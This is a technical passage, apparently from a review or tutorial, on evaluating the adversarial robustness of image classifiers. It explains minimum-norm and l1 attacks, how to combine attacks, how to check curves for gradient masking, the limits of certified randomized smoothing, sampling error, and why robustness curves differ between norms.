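Here δ is the current perturbation, p is the chosen norm and q is its dual norm. The dual norm measures how much a perturbation of size 1 can change a linear score. For l-infinity, the dual norm is l1. If the margin is 2 and the absolute values of its gradient entries sum to 50, the estimated distance from the original image is 2/50 = 0.04, or about 10/255.

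Suppose the attack first succeeds at a radius of 10/255, with γ at 5%. The radius shrinks to 9.5/255 and, if the attack succeeds again, to about 9.0/255. If the model then classifies the input correctly, and γ has fallen to 4%, the radius grows to about 9.4/255. The swings shrink as γ falls, and the radius settles close to the point where the label changes. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes a later variant that starts with an infinite radius instead of an estimate, so the radius doesn't restrict the first steps.

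FMN needs few steps on most models. In tests by Pintor and colleagues, it often came within 10% of its final distance after 10 to 30 queries. They also compared it with PGD on two ordinary ImageNet models, giving each attack 1,000 queries. At the one budget tested in each norm, FMN succeeded on more images in five of the six comparisons and tied in the sixth. On the first model, for example, it succeeded on 38.4% of images at an l1 budget of 1, compared with 31.4% for PGD. One FMN run also gives the rest of the curve, while PGD needs a new run for each budget.

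Minimum-norm attacks can settle on a perturbation much larger than the smallest one, and their output doesn't show when this has happened. Pintor and colleagues showed that the result depends on the settings by tuning each attack separately for every image and then using one setting for all images. The table gives the median l1 distance for a CIFAR-10 model trained on l2 attacks. BB is a boundary-following attack described below.

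| Attack | Tuned for each image | One setting for all images |
|---|---|---|
| FMN | 8.26 | 9.52 |
| BB | 8.62 | 17.13 |
| FAB | 8.79 | 20.48 |

The curve crosses 50% at the median distance. With one setting for all images, BB and FAB would therefore give this model a robust accuracy above 50% at the l1 reference budget of 12, while FMN would give a value below 50%. With settings tuned for each image, all three attacks give a value below 50%.

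FMN also works less well when the gradients near the original image are noisy or close to zero. The BB attack, introduced in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019), avoids that region by starting from a distant image that the model already labels differently. It uses a binary search to find the boundary between the two labels, then follows the boundary towards the original image. On an MNIST model from Mądry and colleagues, BB lowered accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.33 to 49.1%, compared with 60.1% for PGD. On a CIFAR-10 model from the same group, the two attacks differed by only 0.1 points. Adding a second kind of attack may therefore lower measured accuracy a great deal on one model and hardly at all on another, and it is hard to know in advance which will happen.

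### Why l1 needs its own attack

In all three norms, pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, so the attacker can use only the part of the ball that lies inside this box. The box makes little difference for l-infinity and l2 at the usual budgets, but it changes the problem for l1. The steepest l1 step would put the whole budget of 12 on one value, which can change by at most 1.

Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, derived the steepest step that respects the box. The step goes through the values in order of sensitivity and moves each to 0 or 1, whichever raises the loss, until the budget runs out. If the pixel values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each can move by about 0.5 on average, so a step with a budget of 12 changes about 24 values instead of one.

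Earlier l1 attacks also had a flawed projection step. They projected onto the l1 ball and then clipped the result to the box, which can leave much of the budget unused. Take an image with two values, (0.9, 0.5), a budget of 0.5 and a proposed perturbation of (0.6, 0.3). Projecting onto the l1 ball gives (0.4, 0.1). The first value can rise by only 0.1 before it reaches 1, so clipping leaves (0.1, 0.1), which has an l1 size of 0.2. The nearest perturbation that satisfies both limits is (0.1, 0.3), which has an l1 size of 0.4. An attack that always projects in two stages can't reach some of the permitted perturbations. Croce and Hein showed that the exact projection takes essentially no longer to compute than the two-stage version.

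The l1-APGD attack combines the exact projection with two other changes. It starts by changing a fifth of the image's values at each step (614 on a CIFAR-10 image), then changes fewer as the best perturbation so far becomes sparser. It also starts with budgets larger than the target. For a target of 12, it spends 30% of its steps at a budget of 36, another 30% at 24 and the remaining 40% at 12, projecting the perturbation onto the smaller ball each time the budget drops. This helps because the strongest l1 perturbations tend to lie on the edges and corners of the permitted region, which are hard to find from inside it but easier to approach from a larger ball.

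Croce and Hein then built an l1 version of AutoAttack from l1-APGD with two losses, the l1 version of FAB and an adapted Square Attack. They used it to test models on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images at an l1 budget of 12. Five of these models had published l1 results: two models from Maini and colleagues, and one each from Madaan and colleagues, Kim and colleagues, and Xu and Yang.

| Model | Accuracy originally reported | Accuracy under l1-AutoAttack |
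|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Maini and colleagues, first model | 54.0% | 46.8% |
| Maini and colleagues, second model | 53.0% | 46.5% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 7.6% |
| Kim and colleagues | 81.2% | 15.1% |

The first three models were trained on l1 attacks, among others, and their earlier results were 3 to 7 points too high. The last two were trained for l-infinity, and their reported l1 robustness almost entirely disappeared. Croce and Hein had to retrain the Kim model from its published code, so the retraining could account for a small part of that difference.

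Croce and Hein's results also show why an evaluation needs several kinds of attack. One model they tested, by Xiao and colleagues, had 79.4% clean accuracy and gradients that misled most attacks. ALMA, a strong minimum-norm attack, only reduced its accuracy to 75.0%, but Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, reduced it to 20.2%, and the full l1-AutoAttack to 16.9%. On a model that Croce and Hein trained with l1-APGD, however, l1-AutoAttack was slightly weaker than a combination of five other attacks, leaving 60.3% accuracy compared with 59.7%, probably because the model had adapted to the attack used in its training.

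### Combining attacks image by image

The best way to combine attacks is to keep the smallest distance any of them found for each image and draw the curve from these minimums. The table shows two attacks on four images, with distances in units of 1/255.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 20 | 14 | 14 |

At a budget of 8, each attack alone breaks one image and leaves accuracy at 75%. Together they break two, so the combined accuracy is 50%. Taking the lower of the two curves at each budget would still give 75% here. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) used the lower edge of the accuracy curves as their benchmark for 576 attacks, most of them new combinations of existing parts. This is a reasonable way to rank attacks, but it can overestimate a model's robustness.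 They also found that the best attack varied with the dataset, the model and the threat model, which is a good reason to combine several.

Results from fixed-budget attacks can go in the same table. If PGD breaks an image at a budget of 8/255, the size of the perturbation it found, which may be less than 8/255, is an upper bound on that image's l-infinity distance. Measuring any successful perturbation in the other two norms also gives upper bounds there, without running another attack. For example, if an l2 attack succeeds with a perturbation whose l1 size is 10, the image's l1 distance is at most 10.

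The combined curve is an upper bound on true robust accuracy no matter how many attacks contribute to it, because all of them may have missed a smaller adversarial perturbation. Adding attacks or steps can lower the curve but never raise it.

Scionis and colleagues use this to save work when comparing a new model with an established one. If a quick evaluation already puts the new model's curve below the one from a thorough evaluation of the established model, they reject the new model, because further queries on it can only widen the gap. This is sensible for screening, but it doesn't prove that the established model is better. The established model's curve is also an upper bound, and a stronger attack might lower it more than the new model's.

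### How close attacks come to the best known result

Since nobody knows the true distances, researchers compare each attack with the best result from a large pool. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, did this for 102 implementations of 20 attacks. They tested them on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, with a limit of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and gave each fixed-budget attack a search over budgets so that it also produced distances. The smallest distance that any attack found for each image formed the reference curve. They then scored each attack on each model by

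$$\text{closeness} = \frac{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho(0)\,\varepsilon_0 - A^{*}}$$

where ρ(0) is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the reference curve reaches zero, A is the area under the attack's curve up to ε₀, and A* is the area under the reference curve. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best known distance on every image.

An attack can have a high closeness score and still be substantially wrong at one budget. In the ten-image example, clean accuracy is 0.9, the curve reaches zero at 20 and the area under it is 7.5. If an attack finds a distance of 11 instead of 6 for the fifth image, the area rises to 8. The attack's closeness is (18 − 8)/(18 − 7.5), or 95%, but it overestimates accuracy at a budget of 8 by 10 points. With 1,000 images, one miss matters far less, but many misses around the same budget would have the same effect.

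No attack reached an average of 100% in any norm. On CIFAR-10, the minimum-norm attack PDPGD had the best l1 score at 93.2%, followed by l1-APGD at 90.9%. In l2, APGD tied for first at 92.9% with DDN, the minimum-norm attack that FMN builds on. Versions of APGD led in l-infinity with about 97.6%. So a fixed-budget attack with a good search over budgets can compete with attacks designed to find distances.

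Scores depended more on the choice of software than on which of the leading attacks was used. In the ART library, l1-APGD scored only about 26% on CIFAR-10. Cinà and colleagues traced this to a default of five random starts instead of one, which used up the allowed passes before the search reached smaller budgets. The low score partly reflects the limit on passes, but an evaluator with limited computing time would face the same problem. On ImageNet, the original version of APGD scored 36.2% in l2, while a version in another library that used a different loss scored 95.9%.

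Scionis and colleagues (2026) built combinations of minimum-norm attacks for a fixed number of queries. Their pool for the three norms contained FMN, PDPGD, ALMA, DDN, an l2 attack called PDGD, and a minimum-norm version of APGD that shrinks and expands its radius much as FMN does. Each attack could also target any of the nine most likely wrong classes, and most could restart from random points. Starting with no attacks, a program repeatedly added the attack steps that raised average closeness the most per query. It produced combinations that used up to 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

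The experiment covered 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. The program chose its combinations using 17 of the models, and the table compares those combinations with AutoAttack on the 13 held-out models.

| | l1 | l2 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole curve at least as close to the best known as AutoAttack's, at 12,000 queries | 13 of 13 | 12 of 13 | 10 of 13 |
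| Accuracy at the reference budget at least as low as AutoAttack's, at 12,000 queries | 10 of 13 | 13 of 13 | 5 of 13 |
| Mean difference from AutoAttack at the reference budget | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |
| Mean closeness at 4,000 queries | 97.8% | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Mean closeness at 12,000 queries | 98.9% | 99.6% | 99.6% |

Extra queries helped most in l1, where closeness rose by 1.1 points, compared with 0.7 in l2 and 0.3 in l-infinity. Even at 4,000 queries, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack's l1 curve on only 8 of the 13 models. Scionis and colleagues suggest that l-infinity attacks are already close to their limit because researchers have worked on that norm the most. An evaluation with few queries is therefore more likely to overstate robustness in l1 than in l-infinity, so extra computing time is most useful in l1.

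The comparison of whole curves somewhat favours the new combinations. The program selected them to maximise closeness, and the same pool of attacks supplied the reference curve. AutoAttack was designed for single budgets, and its curve came from joining ten points with straight lines, which lie above the true curve wherever it flattens out. At the reference budgets, where neither problem arises, AutoAttack was slightly stronger on most models in l-infinity. However, it used up to about 7,000 queries per image for a single budget, while the new combinations produced an entire curve with 12,000.

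Every attack in the pool also relies on gradients, so the pool could badly overestimate the robust accuracy of a model like the one by Xiao and colleagues. An evaluator can cover this gap by running AutoAttack at a few budgets, each time only on the images that the minimum-norm attacks haven't already broken at that budget, and keeping the smaller distance for each image. Neither method is consistently stronger, even on a single model. On an ImageNet model that Engstrom and colleagues trained against l-infinity attacks, AutoAttack found the lower accuracy in l-infinity (32.2% versus 33.1%), and the minimum-norm combination found the lower accuracy in l2 (3.4% versus 4.3%).

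## Checking whether a plateau or a drop is real

A flat stretch in a measured curve may be real, or the attack may have missed adversarial perturbations in that range. A common cause of such misses is gradient masking, a property of a model that makes gradient-based attacks fail even though adversarial perturbations exist. Sudden drops can also mislead, because some come from the scoring rule or the measurement method rather than the model.

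Carlini and colleagues recommend a series of checks that expose many of these faults. An evaluator can start with the cheapest:

1. Accuracy must not rise with the budget. A rise proves that the attack missed something at the larger budget. This check needs the raw results of a fixed-budget attack, before the evaluator carries successes forward. A minimum-norm attack always passes, because its curve comes from a list of distances.
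2. Accuracy must fall to chance, and eventually to zero, at very large budgets. If it levels off higher, the attack is failing, and its results at small budgets are suspect too.
3. Doubling the number of iterations should not lower accuracy much. If it does, the attack stopped too early, and the evaluator should keep doubling until the result settles. A one-step attack that beats a many-step attack also points to a fault in the many-step attack.
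4. Attacks without gradients should not beat attacks with them. A gradient-based attack has more information, so it should fail on very few images that a gradient-free attack can break. Carlini and colleagues regard a worse result as strong evidence of gradient masking.

### An exact limit on any plateau

For the second check, one limit follows from simple arithmetic. Let g be a plain grey image in which every value is 0.5. Since the values of any image x lie between 0 and 1,

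$$\|g-x\|_\infty = \max_i |0.5-x_i| \le 0.5$$

If pixel values range from 0 to 1, an attacker with an l-infinity budget of 0.5 can turn every test image into the same uniform gray image. The classifier gives that image a single label, such as "frog", which is wrong for every test image that doesn't show a frog. With ten equally common classes, the label is wrong for 90% of the images, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. On an unbalanced sample, the limit is the share of the most common class.

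If PGD leaves 35% accuracy at this budget, it has failed to find existing adversarial examples for at least 25% of the images, whatever the model. If pixel values are stored as whole numbers, the budget needs to be 128/255, because 127.5 is not an available grey level. That is four times the largest l-infinity budget in the CIFAR-10 grid, so this check takes one extra run.

At an l-infinity budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so accuracy must be zero unless the model gives every input the same label.

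The grey image is less useful in the other norms because on CIFAR-10 it can be as far away as 27.7 in l2 and 1,536 in l1, far beyond any budget of interest. Other test images give a tighter limit. If the model gives another test image a label that would be wrong for the original, replacing the original with that image is a successful attack, so the original's smallest adversarial distance is at most the distance between the two. Carlini and colleagues put the median l2 distance from an MNIST digit to the most similar image with a different label at less than 9, so a reported median l2 robustness above 9 can't be right.

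### Masking in ballot scanners

Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, found gradient masking in models that nobody had tried to defend. They trained classifiers to distinguish filled from empty bubbles on scanned ballots, in some cases adding ambiguous marks to the training data. They ran APGD in l-infinity on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles that each model had classified correctly, using two versions of the attack, one with cross-entropy as its loss and one with the difference between the two class scores.

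| Model | Loss used by the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, ambiguous marks included | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| | Score difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20, clear marks only | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 92.1% | 50.0% | 0% |
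| SimpleCNN, ambiguous marks included | Cross-entropy | 100% | 82.5% | 50.0% | 49.8% | 49.8% | 50.0% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 82.4% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16, ambiguous marks included | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 49.2% | 2.0% | 0% | 45.3% |
| | Score difference | 100% | 100% | 49.5% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |

The four networks fail the checks in different ways. Under cross-entropy, the first ResNet-20 appears to become more robust as the budget grows, although its true accuracy is zero even at 4/255. The second stays at 100% at every budget, so it fails only the second check. SimpleCNN levels off at 50%, which is chance for two equally common classes, and the fault is clear only from the requirement that accuracy be zero at a budget of 1. VGG-16 reaches zero at 64/255 and then recovers to 45.3%, so an evaluator who stopped at 64/255 would have seen nothing wrong.

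The cause was rounding. For one image, the ResNet-20 gave the two classes scores of 49.2 and −48.6. To turn scores into confidences, the network raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum. The smaller confidence should have been about 3 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer rounded it to zero, and the larger one became exactly 1. The gradient of cross-entropy is proportional to the gap between these confidences and the correct answer, so it was also zero. With a zero gradient, PGD doesn't move the image. The score difference avoids the problem because it skips the conversion into confidences.

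Doubling the number of iterations would not have revealed this, since a stuck attack also gives a stable result. Random starting points may help, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that zero gradients can return after the first step. Attacking with at least two losses is more reliable. AutoAttack does this, but its second loss needs at least three classes, so it would not have worked on the ballots without modification.

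The same experiment contains a real plateau. A support vector machine, which scores each image with one weighted sum, kept 50.0% accuracy from 4/255 to 16/255 and 49.9% at 32/255, then fell to zero at 64/255. Both losses gave these figures. The model is linear, so its gradient has the same direction everywhere and the attack moves in the right direction from its first step. The plateau exists because every empty bubble changes label once the budget reaches 4/255, while almost every filled one keeps its label beyond 32/255.

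*Auto-ART* (2026), a review of the field, lists masking as a recurring pitfall in research on defences and gives two further examples. Some settings of TRADES, a form of adversarial training, cause masking that leads to overestimated robustness. Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it can give attackers incorrect gradients.

### The MNIST model that looked robust in l2

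*Keep It Real* (2025), a study of defences that compress images, argues that changing the budget doesn't change how badly a model masks its gradients, so if a model consistently fails at large budgets, its robustness at small ones is more likely to be genuine. The VGG-16 results fit this argument up to 64/255, where the two losses give nearly the same accuracy. But an older case shows that measured accuracy can fall at large budgets and still be far too high at small ones.

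Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST model on l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.3 and reported 89.6% accuracy at that budget. The best outside attack that Brendel and colleagues knew of lowered this only to 88.4%. The model's measured l2 robustness, however, depended heavily on the attack. The table gives the median l2 distance that three minimum-norm attacks found for this model and for the same group's CIFAR-10 model. C&W is Carlini and Wagner's attack, then a standard choice for l2, and BB is the boundary-following attack that Brendel and colleagues introduced.

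| Attack | MNIST model | CIFAR-10 model |
|---|---|---|
| C&W | 3.24 | 0.75 |
| DDN | 1.59 | 0.73 |
| BB | 1.15 | 0.72 |

On MNIST, C&W overestimated the median distance by a factor of at least 2.8. At an l2 budget of 2, C&W would have left more than half of the digits correctly classified, while BB would have left fewer than half. Neither of the first two checks would have caught the error, because a curve drawn from distances can't rise and a median of 3.24 is well below the limit of 9.

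Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, explained what goes wrong. They trained the same architecture on l-infinity attacks and found that its first layer had learned to ignore faint pixels. In simplified form, each filter computes

$$z = \max\big(0,\; \alpha\,(x-0.3)\big)$$

where x is a pixel value and α is a positive constant. Most pixels in an MNIST image are black, with a value of 0. An l-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.3 can raise them only to 0.3, where the output is still zero, so the filter is a genuine defence against that attacker.

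An l2 attacker can concentrate the change on fewer pixels. A budget of 2 can raise 16 black pixels to 0.5, since √(16 × 0.5²) = 2, and all 16 then pass the threshold. But the filter's gradient is zero at a pixel value of 0, so a gradient-based attack gets no indication that a larger change to that pixel would have an effect. The same applies in l1.

Tramèr and Boneh's model kept high accuracy under gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks. They added attacks that use only the predicted label, such as the Boundary Attack, which starts from a misclassified image and moves towards the original by trial and error. Under the full set of attacks, the model kept 91.1% accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, but only 11.3% at an l2 budget of 2 and 12.1% at an l1 budget of 10. The fourth check therefore exposes this kind of masking if the evaluator runs it in l1 and l2 as well as l-infinity.

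The two models trained on attacks in all three norms still used thresholds against l-infinity attacks and masked their gradients in l1 and l2. The better one kept 52.4% accuracy when the attacker could choose any of the three norms for each image. Models trained only on l1 or only on l2 attacks seemed to be genuinely robust in their own norm, with 78.5% and 71.8% accuracy respectively. Tramèr and Boneh found this surprising, because the l-infinity model had a lower loss on gradient-based l1 and l2 attacks than the models trained against them. Masking gradients can therefore be a very effective way to lower the training loss.

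### Repeating the checks in each norm

The MNIST filter misleads l1 and l2 attacks but not l-infinity attacks, so passing every check in l-infinity provides little evidence about the other two curves. The iteration check can also give different answers in different norms. Scionis and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 model by Rade, trained on l-infinity attacks, with increasing numbers of queries per image:

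| Queries per image | Accuracy at l1 12 | Accuracy at l-infinity 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 7.0% | 57.5% |
| 8,000 | 4.9% | 57.5% |
| 12,000 | 4.4% | 57.4% |

The first 4,000 queries were almost enough in l-infinity, but in l1 the extra queries found adversarial examples for more than a third of the images that were still classified correctly after the first 4,000.

Gradient-free attacks also need enough queries to be a useful check. Carlini and colleagues note that gradient-based attacks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations, whereas gradient-free attacks can require more than 100,000 queries. So a gradient-free attack that fails after 1,000 queries is weak evidence that the gradients are sound. Some of these attacks also rely on the model's confidence values, so a model that rounds them can block the attacks by accident. Attacks that use only the predicted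 label avoid this problem but are slower. Models that add random noise to their computations can defeat both kinds.

Two other tests don't depend on the tested model's gradients. An evaluator can create adversarial images on a similar, undefended model and see whether they also fool the defended one. The evaluator can also try random perturbations, for which Carlini and colleagues suggest a few hundred thousand samples on about a hundred images. If either test fools the model on images where the main attack failed, the main attack needs to be improved.

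### Models that reject suspicious inputs

Some models may refuse to label an image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained a network to become less confident as a perturbation grows, so that a simple confidence threshold can filter out attacked images. On each attacked training image, the target is a mixture of the correct label and equal confidence in every class. The weight on the correct label is

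$$\lambda = \left(1-\min\Big(1,\frac{\|\delta\|_\infty}{\varepsilon}\Big)\right)^{\rho}$$

where δ is the perturbation, ε is the training budget and ρ sets how quickly the weight falls. With ρ = 10 and ten classes, the target confidence in the true class is 100% on the clean image, 41% at a tenth of the training budget and 10.1% at half of it. Equal confidence in every class would be 10%.

The class scores are therefore supposed to be nearly tied for inputs close to each image, and a small perturbation can easily give a wrong class the highest score. Scionis and colleagues included this model in their comparison and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. Its accuracy was 0.0% at the reference budget in all three norms, under both AutoAttack and their own attacks. That result is correct for a user who ignores the confidence values, but the test left out the part of the system meant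 to stop the attack.

Stutz and colleagues first set the confidence threshold so that the model rejects at most 1% of the clean images it classifies correctly. They then measure accuracy and robustness on the inputs that remain. The attack must maximise confidence in a wrong class, because a wrong label with low confidence no longer counts as a success. An ordinary attack that stops as soon as the label changes would make the model look much safer than it is.

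Even the two-stage score should be reported with how often the model refuses to answer. An attacker who only wants to stop a system from working may be satisfied with a rejection, and some applications need an answer even when an image is noisy. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting how clean accuracy changes with the rejection threshold.

### Certified curves that end abruptly

A certified curve plots, for each perturbation size, the share of images that a model provably classifies correctly under every perturbation up to that size. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, while a curve measured with attacks is an upper bound. If a model's certified curve is clearly higher than its attack curve at any size, one of the two calculations is wrong.

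Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method that works for large networks in l2. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies every copy and returns the most common label. The noise level σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. If the network gives the winning label with probability at least p, where p is above one half, no perturbation smaller than

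$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve; for example, Φ⁻¹(0.975) is about 1.96.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a lower bound from n noisy copies, with a small probability α that the bound is wrong. The best possible outcome is that all n copies get the same label. Even then, the bound is only α^(1/n), which is less than 1. Cohen and colleagues used α = 0.001 and n = 100,000, which gives

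$$p = 0.001^{1/100{,}000} \approx 0.99993, \qquad R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(0.99993) \approx 3.81\,\sigma$$

With a noise level of 0.25, the certified curve has to drop to zero just above an l2 budget of 0.95. It ends at 1.91 with a noise level of 0.5, and at 3.81 with a noise level of 1.0. A network that gave every input the same label would be immune to all perturbations, but its certified curve would still end at the same budget for each noise level.

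More samples move this ceiling very slowly:

| Noisy copies per image | Largest radius the method can certify |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.20 σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81 σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35 σ |

Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 noisy copies. Using ten times as many would take about two and a half minutes per image and raise the largest certifiable radius by only 14%. A higher noise level raises that radius without more copies, but it usually lowers accuracy at small budgets. A vertical drop at 3.81 σ therefore results from the measurement's limit, while a gradual decline before that point depends on the model.

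The ceiling can also reveal errors in published results. A summary table by Cohen and colleagues gives 19% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 2.0 with a noise level of 0.5. With their usual settings, no radius above 1.91 can be certified at that noise level, so the entry probably belongs to a different noise level.

### How much the choice of test images matters

Even a perfect attack measures accuracy only on the images tested. For N randomly chosen images and a robust accuracy of ρ, the 95% margin of error is approximately

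$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{N}}$$

With 1,000 images and an accuracy near 50%, the 95% margin of sampling error is about ±3.1 percentage points. It falls to ±1.9 points near 10% accuracy, and to ±1.0 at 50% accuracy on the full 10,000-image CIFAR-10 test set. Sampling error can raise or lower the measured robust accuracy, while a failed attack can only raise it.

The margin for a drop between two budgets is often smaller than the margin for either accuracy alone, because the same images are tested at both. If 50 of 1,000 images have distances between the two budgets, the drop is 5 points, with a margin of about ±1.4. If no images have distances in that range, the curve is flat and the formula gives a misleading margin of zero. A better estimate is the largest share of such images that the wider population could plausibly contain when the sample has none. For a sample of 1,000, that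 share is probably below 0.3%. This limit applies only to the distances that the attack measured, so it can't rule out masking.

Testing two models on the same images also allows a more precise comparison than their separate margins suggest. Suppose model A withstands the attack on 30 of 1,000 images where model B fails, and B withstands it on 10 where A fails. Model A leads by 2 percentage points, with a margin of about ±1.2, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. If the counts are 110 and 90 instead, the lead is still 2 points, but the margin grows to ±2.8. Readers can't distinguish these cases using only the two accuracy figures, so evaluators should publish the result for each image.

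## Why the three curves drop at different budgets

A model's l-infinity, l2 and l1 curves drop at different budgets because each norm measures distance differently. All three curves depend on how far images are from the same decision boundary, the surface in image space where the predicted label changes. For a linear classifier, a short calculation gives the distance in each norm exactly, and it also explains a good deal about neural networks.

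### One boundary, three distances

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight, adds the results and a constant b, and picks the class from the sign of the total. The score of an image x is

$$s(x) = w\cdot x + b = \sum_i w_i x_i + b$$

A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, and the label changes once the score crosses zero. Hölder's inequality, a standard result about norms, limits how far a perturbation of a given size can move the score:

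$$|w\cdot\delta| \le \|\delta\|_p\,\|w\|_q$$

Here p is the attacker's norm and q is its dual norm. To bring the score to zero, the attacker needs |w·δ| to be at least |s(x)|, so the perturbation must have a size of at least |s(x)| divided by the dual norm of the weights. Risse and colleagues show that a perturbation of exactly this size is always enough if pixel values can change freely. The smallest adversarial distance of a correctly classified image is therefore

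$$d_p(x) = \frac{|s(x)|}{\|w\|_q}$$

For example, suppose an image has four values, the weights are (4, −2, 2, 1) and the score is 1.8.

| Attacker's norm | Dual norm of the weights | Smallest distance | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | sum of absolute weights, 9 | 0.20 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) |
| l2 | length, 5 | 0.36 | (−0.288, 0.144, −0.144, −0.072) |
| l1 | largest absolute weight, 4 | 0.45 | (−0.45, 0, 0, 0) |

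Each perturbation lowers the score by exactly 1.8 and has the same pattern as a PGD step in that norm.

Only the score varies from image to image, so with these weights every image's l2 distance is 1.8 times its l-infinity distance, and its l1 distance is 2.25 times. If accuracy falls to 50% at an l-infinity budget of 0.1, it does so at 0.18 in l2 and 0.225 in l1. The three curves are the same curve stretched horizontally, with the plateaus and steep sections in the same order. Göpfert and colleagues proved this for the three norms, and Risse and colleagues extended it to all l_p norms.

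The result is exact only for two classes. With ten classes, an image has nine possible wrong labels, each with its own weight differences and stretch factors, so the nearest wrong label in l-infinity may differ from the nearest in l1.

### The order at equal budgets

At the same numerical budget, l-infinity accuracy can never be higher than l2 accuracy, and l2 accuracy can never be higher than l1 accuracy. This holds for every classifier, linear or not. For any perturbation,

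$$\max_i \delta_i^2 \;\le\; \sum_i \delta_i^2 \;\le\; \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|\Big)^2$$

The right-hand inequality holds because multiplying out the square gives all the terms in the middle plus others that can't be negative. Taking square roots shows that the l-infinity size is at most the l2 size, which is at most the l1 size. A successful attack within an l1 budget of ε is therefore also within an l2 budget and an l-infinity budget of ε, so

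$$\rho_\infty(\varepsilon) \le \rho_2(\varepsilon) \le \rho_1(\varepsilon)$$

Göpfert and colleagues reach the same order, although one sentence in their explanation reverses the norm inequality. They add that proving robustness in l-infinity is enough to prove it in any other norm. This is correct when the budgets are numerically equal but has little practical use, because withstanding l-infinity 8/255 guarantees l1 robustness only up to 0.031, and the l1 reference budget is 12. Scores at the three reference budgets can come in any order.

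### How many pixel values the classifier uses

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier has k weights of equal size a, and the other 3,072 − k are zero. The absolute weights sum to ka, their length is a√k and the largest is a. Now take an image whose l-infinity distance is exactly 8/255. Its score must be ka × 8/255, so its other two distances are

$$d_2 = \frac{ka\cdot 8/255}{a\sqrt{k}} = \sqrt{k}\cdot\frac{8}{255}, \qquad d_1 = \frac{ka\cdot 8/255}{a} = k\cdot\frac{8}{255}$$

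| Nonzero weights (k) | l2 distance | At l2 0.5 | l1 distance | At l1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.31 | fails | 3.1 | fails |
| 300 | 0.54 | survives | 9.4 | fails |
| 3,072 | 1.74 | survives | 96.4 | survives |

All three classifiers fail on this image at the same l-infinity budget, but their results differ in l2 and l1. A classifier stays correct at the l2 reference budget if it uses at least 255 of the image's values, and at the l1 reference budget if it uses at least 383. A classifier that relies on a small part of the image can therefore do well in l-infinity and badly in l1.

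With unequal weights, √k becomes the sum of the absolute weights divided by the l2 norm of the weight vector, and k becomes the same sum divided by the largest absolute weight. A single large weight can greatly reduce the l1 distance given by the formula. Suppose one weight is 30 and the other 3,071 are each 1. An image with an l-infinity distance of 8/255 then has a score of 97.3, which gives an l2 distance of 1.54 and an l1 distance of only 3.2.

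The l1 figure is wrong for a real image because it ignores the limits on pixel values. It assumes the attacker can change one value by 3.2, but a value can change by at most 1, which lowers the score by 30. The remaining 67.3 has to come from values with a weight of 1, where lowering the score by one unit takes one unit of budget. The true l1 distance is therefore at least 68.3, well above the reference budget of 12. The l1 step that Croce and Hein derived, which respects the pixel limits, changes about 24 values at this budget, so the average of roughly the 24 largest weights is a better guide to l1 robustness than the single largest weight.

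Pixel limits can also affect the l-infinity distance. An attacker can't darken a black pixel or lighten a white one, so some of the weights may be unusable. If this blocks 150 of the 300 weights in the earlier example, the l-infinity distance doubles to 16/255 and the l2 distance rises from 0.54 to 0.77. The l1 distance stays at 9.4, because the attacker can still put the whole change on the other values. The blocked values differ between images, so even a two-class linear classifier's curves are only approximately stretched copies of each other.

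### What training does to the gradient

A network's score isn't a weighted sum of pixel values, but very close to an image it behaves almost like one, with the gradient in place of the weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, used this approximation to work out what adversarial training does. The strongest small perturbation of size ε raises the loss by about ε times the dual norm of the loss gradient g. If training gives equal weight to the clean image and the attacked one, the total loss is approximately

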